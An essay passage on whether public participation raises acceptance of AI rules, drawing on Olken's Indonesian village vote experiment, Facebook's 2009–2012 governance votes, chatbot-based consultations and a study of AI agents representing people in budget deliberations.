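Companies' own exercises rarely come with such a commitment. In *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, DemocracyNext objects that the companies set the agenda and aren't bound by the results, and asks whether this is oversight or a sophisticated search for legitimacy. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that a randomly selected council of citizens choose a small set of AI constitutions, and that only companies that adopt one of them be able to win federal contracts. The council's choices would therefore have consequences, which is what mattered most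 in Ireland, although users would still have to learn that the council existed.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could also decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, so that they can act quickly within limits the public has seen. This would suit an assembly because it takes months to organise. Its influence would also be easy to check, since anyone could compare what officials did with the limits it had set.

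The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has concentrated too much on random selection and deliberation, and should instead study lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. For AI rules, those publics might include trade unions, professional bodies or online communities. A courier may care more about what a riders' association thinks of a new deadline than about what a temporary assembly of a hundred strangers decides, even if those strangers closely resemble the population. No experiment appears to have compared the two kinds of group.

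## Can participation be extended to whole populations?

Since outsiders don't reliably accept rules that a few people made, a company might try to give everyone a say. Numbers matter here because a benefit confined to participants almost vanishes in an average over all users. Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's 200 million users help to write a rule, and that each becomes 0.5 standard deviations more willing to accept it. The average gain is:

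(1,000 ÷ 200,000,000) × 0.5 = 0.0000025 standard deviations

No survey could detect a change that small. A useful estimate also has to include people who hear about the process without taking part:

average gain = t × P + (1 − t) × a × N

Here t is the share of users who take part, and P is their average gain. The share of the remaining users who hear about the process is a, and their average gain is N. The table keeps P at 0.5 and sets N at 0.2, which is roughly the gain the Irish experiment found for an assembly whose advice parliament followed.

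| Share who take part | Share of the others who hear about it | Average gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% (1,000 people) | 0% | 0.0000025 |
| 0.0005% (1,000 people) | 25% | 0.05 |
| 10% (20 million people) | 0% | 0.05 |
| 10% (20 million people) | 25% | 0.095 |
| 79% (158 million people) | 100% | 0.44 |

Telling a quarter of users about a panel of 1,000 would therefore do as much good as getting 20 million people to take part without anyone else hearing about it. But this depends on N. If the people who hear about the panel suspect a publicity stunt and N is −0.2, the second row becomes a loss of 0.05. High turnout is safer because its benefit depends less on how non-participants react.

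The formula may also overstate the benefit of high turnout, because P probably shrinks as more people take part and each has less influence. The gain may also fade as users leave. If a fifth of users leave each year and are replaced, only about half of the original voters will remain after three years, and their replacements will have inherited the rule, as the later groups in Bonn did.

### Village votes in Indonesia

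The best evidence that a mass vote can raise acceptance across a whole community comes from a field experiment in 49 Indonesian villages, reported in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010). The villages were applying to a national programme that funded small projects such as roads, wells and irrigation. Each village proposed one general project and one that only women chose. Hamlets within the village nominated options, and a village meeting normally picked the winners. About 48 people, mostly officials and representatives, attended a typical meeting, out of an average village population of 2,200.

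Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to hold a direct vote instead, while 32 kept the meetings. The hamlets drew up the options the same way in both groups. In the voting villages, officials gave every eligible adult a voting card, each hamlet had a polling place or shared a nearby one, and the ballot had a picture of each project. Turnout averaged 79%, or 807 people per village.

Interviewers then surveyed five people in each village, four of them chosen at random and one from the attendance list of an earlier meeting. Because they interviewed people whether or not they had voted, the results come close to the average gain in the formula. These are the main differences between villages that voted and villages that held meetings:

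| | Effect of holding a vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Said the project matched their wishes | +21 |
| Said they would benefit from the project | +18 |
| Were satisfied with the programme | +13 |
| Said they would contribute labour, money or goods | +17 |

Villages that voted and villages that held meetings chose similar kinds of general project. Roads and bridges made up 59% of the winners in the first group and 61% in the second. In villages that voted, the winning projects were more often in central hamlets and less often in the most populous ones, so the vote changed who benefited. When Olken adjusted for each project's type and location and for how well it matched people's preferences, the effect of voting on perceived fairness fell only from 6 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. The effect on willingness to contribute fell from 17 percentage points to 10, so better-placed projects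 may explain some of that gain.

The women's projects offer some evidence about informed outsiders. Men had no vote on these projects, but men in the voting villages were 20 percentage points more likely than men in the other villages to know which one had won. They rated the women's choice only about 1 point out of 100 fairer than the other men did, compared with a 7-point difference among women. This suggests that villagers had to take part to get the benefit, and that N was close to zero. But the men's figure has a margin of error of more than 8 points either way, so the men may have gained as much as the women.

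Voting also came with more information and more persuasion. People in the voting villages were 34 percentage points more likely to say that someone had lobbied them to support a project or a representative. Olken found no sign that village leaders had bought support with gifts or parties, but could not rule out promises of future favours. One village head, for instance, persuaded one hamlet to back another's project by promising to lobby later for a road for the first hamlet.

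The survey took place before construction began, so it measured people's stated willingness to contribute rather than their actual contributions. It also came soon after the votes, and satisfaction might have faded once people saw that the projects were much the same as before. The vote did not improve people's opinion of the village head or of Indonesia's president. If the same held for an AI company, users who voted on a rule might accept it without coming to trust the company more.

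### Why an online vote may differ

A villager had one vote among about 800, and a vote on a platform's rules could involve a million times as many people. The villagers also understood their options, such as a road or a well, and their own hamlets had proposed them. Neither is likely to be true of a vote on a chatbot's rules.

Neighbours can also hold each other to a decision. A villager who promised to help build a road but didn't turn up would have to explain himself to those who did. That social pressure might make him keep his promise, but it is mostly missing online, where nobody sees a chatbot user reword a refused request. This is so even if voting makes the chatbot's rules seem as fair as the village's decision.

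The alternative to a vote also differs. In the villages it was a small meeting dominated by officials, and until 1998 the villagers had lived under President Suharto's authoritarian government, so a direct vote may have been unusually welcome. Voting also had more effect in poorer villages, raising perceived fairness by about 12 points out of 100 in a village near the bottom of the sample for household spending but not at all in one near the top. Olken could not explain this by differences in education or earlier political participation. Most chatbot users in rich countries are far better off than any of these villagers, so it would be rash to assume the pattern extends to them.

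### Facebook's votes

Facebook tried letting all its users vote on its rules. In February 2009 it adopted terms that let it keep using people's information for advertising after they had left the site. Users and privacy groups protested, and the company responded by inviting comments and votes on future changes. According to *A Democracy called Facebook?* by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, a proposal went to a vote if it attracted more than 7,000 comments. The result was binding only if at least 30% of the users who had logged in during the previous 30 days voted.

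Only three of twelve proposals reached a vote, and the first of those skipped the comment stage. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* gives the turnout for the first vote, the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* for the second, and Elliot Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) for the third. Schrage was Facebook's vice president of communications and public policy.

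| Vote | People who voted | Share of active users | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 0.3% | 74% for the new policies | Adopted the new policies |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for the old policies | Adopted the new policies |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88% for the old policies | Adopted the new policies |

None of the votes came near the 30% threshold. In the first, voters backed the company's proposal, and Facebook said it would treat the result as valid anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). In the other two, voters rejected the proposals and Facebook applied the threshold. Users could fairly conclude that their votes counted only when they agreed with the company.

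The December 2012 proposal included abolishing the votes. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Schrage (2012) explained that the 7,000-comment trigger had encouraged people to send many comments rather than good ones. By then Facebook also had over a billion users and was a public company that answered to regulators around the world. It kept a seven-day comment period and promised webcasts with its privacy chief.

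The complaint about comments was partly true. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, had set up a website to gather the 7,000 comments needed for the June vote, and many users pasted in the same text. But people had to post in bulk because the system gave them no other way to get a vote. Facebook said in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) that comments had led to dozens of substantive changes since 2009. Engelmann and colleagues thought comments had little or no influence on the decisions.

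### Why so few people voted

Many users never knew about the votes. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments posted around the final vote and found frequent complaints about poor notice. Some people found Facebook's email in a spam folder the day after voting closed. Facebook says it made substantial efforts to tell people by email and in their news feeds. Voting was also hard work, because users had to find the right page, read a long legal document and use a separate app. They could only accept or reject the whole package.

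In an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 American congressional elections, messages on the site raised turnout, especially when they told people that their friends had voted. Engelmann and colleagues point out that Facebook did not use these methods for its own votes.

The threshold gave people a reason not to vote. Making the December vote binding would have taken about 318 million people, so anyone who knew this could see that voting was probably pointless. People who liked the 2012 changes had even less reason to vote, since low turnout let Facebook adopt them anyway. Goldman (2012), in *Facebook Isn't–and Shouldn't Be–A Democracy*, considered the threshold far too high, but also argued that users had never wanted Facebook to be a democracy. Turnout in all three votes was too low to meet even a 1% threshold.

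A lower threshold would have made the results binding without making them representative. The share of all users who hold a view is:

overall share = turnout × share among voters + (1 − turnout) × share among non-voters

In December 2012, 88% of the 0.06% of users who voted wanted to keep the old policies. Depending on what non-voters wanted, support among all users could have been anywhere from 0.06% to 99.99%. In a village with 79% turnout, a project that won 60% of the vote would have the support of between 47% and 68% of eligible adults. The nearly 670,000 people who voted in 2012 had selected themselves, many of them after a campaign against the changes, so their votes are little evidence of what other users wanted. A random sample of that size would have been accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

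No one appears to have measured whether voting made Facebook's users more willing to accept its policies. The formula suggests that any benefit was tiny. If voting in December had raised voters' acceptance by 0.5 standard deviations, the average gain across all users would have been about 0.0003. If 5% of the other users had heard that Facebook overrode the result, and their acceptance had fallen by 0.1 standard deviations, the average loss would have been 0.005, or 16 times as much. Such a loss is plausible because overturning a vote clearly reduced acceptance in the Swedish classroom experiment.

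### Asking everyone through a chatbot

A chatbot could ask people for their views while they are using it, which would take much less effort than Facebook's votes required. In Noema, Landemore proposes that the big AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million. The answers would inform a draft constitution within months, which people could then correct through slower deliberations with each other.

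Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users across 159 countries in one week. The users described how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, but did not vote on rules. If Claude had 40 million users, the interviews would have reached 0.2% of them, a smaller share than took part in Facebook's first vote. Landemore concedes that a constitution based on unrepresentative input would have limited legitimacy, and compares it with early democratic constitutions that men wrote without women.

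AI models would have to summarise the answers, which could distort them. Landemore cites an investigation in which The Economist found that models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it covered. People would also talk only to an AI at this stage, whereas Polis at least let participants vote on each other's statements.

### AI agents as representatives

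Another way to include more people is to give each person an AI agent that argues on their behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026). They recruited 746 Americans, matching the population by age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person tried three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities in an area of AI policy. In the area of privacy, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and payment for the use of personal data.

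In the first process, direct discussion, the participant exchanged messages with four AI agents playing members of the public, while another AI drafted and revised the budget. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant in a short text chat and then took their place in a similar discussion. In the third, an AI interviewed the participant, read four invented interviews and wrote the budget alone. Participants went through the three processes in random order, with a randomly chosen topic for each process.

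Direct discussion was the most popular. When people compared the processes at the end, they gave it an average of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI. The researchers also measured how much of the advantage of direct discussion the agents kept:

share recovered = (agent − single AI) ÷ (direct discussion − single AI)

The first two columns of figures show how far each process scored above the single AI, in standard deviations:

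| Measure | Direct discussion | Agent | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparison at the end | 0.57 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during each process | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Procedural justice | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |

(The last percentage comes from unrounded scores.) Anthis and colleagues highlight the 68% and the 82%. The 68% is the most favourable of the three satisfaction measures; on the other two, agents appear to recover about half of the benefit or less. Agents and direct discussion did not differ significantly on procedural justice, but the true gap could be zero or as large as 0.12 standard deviations, or 40% of direct discussion's advantage over the single AI.

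These percentages also make the benefits sound bigger than they are. On most measures, even direct discussion scored less than 0.4 standard deviations higher than the single AI. The single AI had also interviewed everyone, so the study compares three ways of having a say and can't show whether any of them is better than having no say.

If the results held for real rules, agents could still be the better choice for a large population. Direct discussion raised perceived fairness by 0.30 and using agents raised it by 0.25, so agents would produce a larger total gain if more than 1.2 times as many people took part. For satisfaction after the process, the threshold is about 1.5 times as many. Reaching these numbers seems achievable, because a short interview takes less effort than a debate and a person's agent could attend many discussions.

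It is unclear whether the results would hold, because no other humans took part in the discussions. Being heard by four AI characters may mean less to people than being heard by fellow citizens, particularly if they value having a say because it shows them respect. When the researchers asked people to compare the agents with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly, but nobody had tried the human version. The budgets were also not binding, and the study did not measure compliance. In the workplace experiment by Fulay and colleagues, an AI interview made people feel heard without clearly making them more willing to comply.

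The drafting AI may also have made the discussions seem unusually responsive. Its instructions were to move at least one priority by 10 percentage points or more in most revisions, unless the group clearly favoured the existing draft, whereas companies seldom revise their rules so readily.

### Unequal agents

People might also lose faith in agents if some turned out to be more persuasive than others. Anthis and colleagues ran nearly 6,000 discussions between agents representing invented people, and varied the instructions that each agent received. They measured influence by how closely the group's final budget matched what the represented person wanted:

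match = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

Suppose someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group gives each one 25. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the match is 80.

Agents had more influence if they spoke later in each round, or if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific percentages. In a repeat of the experiment with Google's Gemini models, having an agent in the discussion improved a person's match with the group's budget by 6.2 points, compared with groups where they had no agent. Telling the agent to write 100 words per message instead of 5 added about 3.4 points, and making it as uncooperative as possible instead of as cooperative as possible added about 3.1, so together these two instructions could matter as much as having an agent at all.

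An agent's influence also depended on the model it used. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on four rival models, and agents based on the most capable Gemini model had slightly more than those based on the least capable. If people brought their own agents, those who paid for a better model could get more of what they wanted.

Users would have good reason to exploit this. Participants whose agents were less cooperative liked being represented by an agent more, relative to speaking for themselves, and one person with a milder agent complained that it had been "steamrolled". But if everybody told their agent to be long-winded and stubborn, nobody would gain an advantage and the groups might struggle to agree. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how many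 turns each agent gets, which could help, but they have not tested it.

The researchers also haven't tested agents at the scale that would justify using them. Their test groups had five members, and millions of agents can't hold one conversation. They suggest having small committees send their proposals to other committees for revision. But a user's agent might win an argument in the first committee and the next committee might reverse the result, so the user's participation would have no effect.
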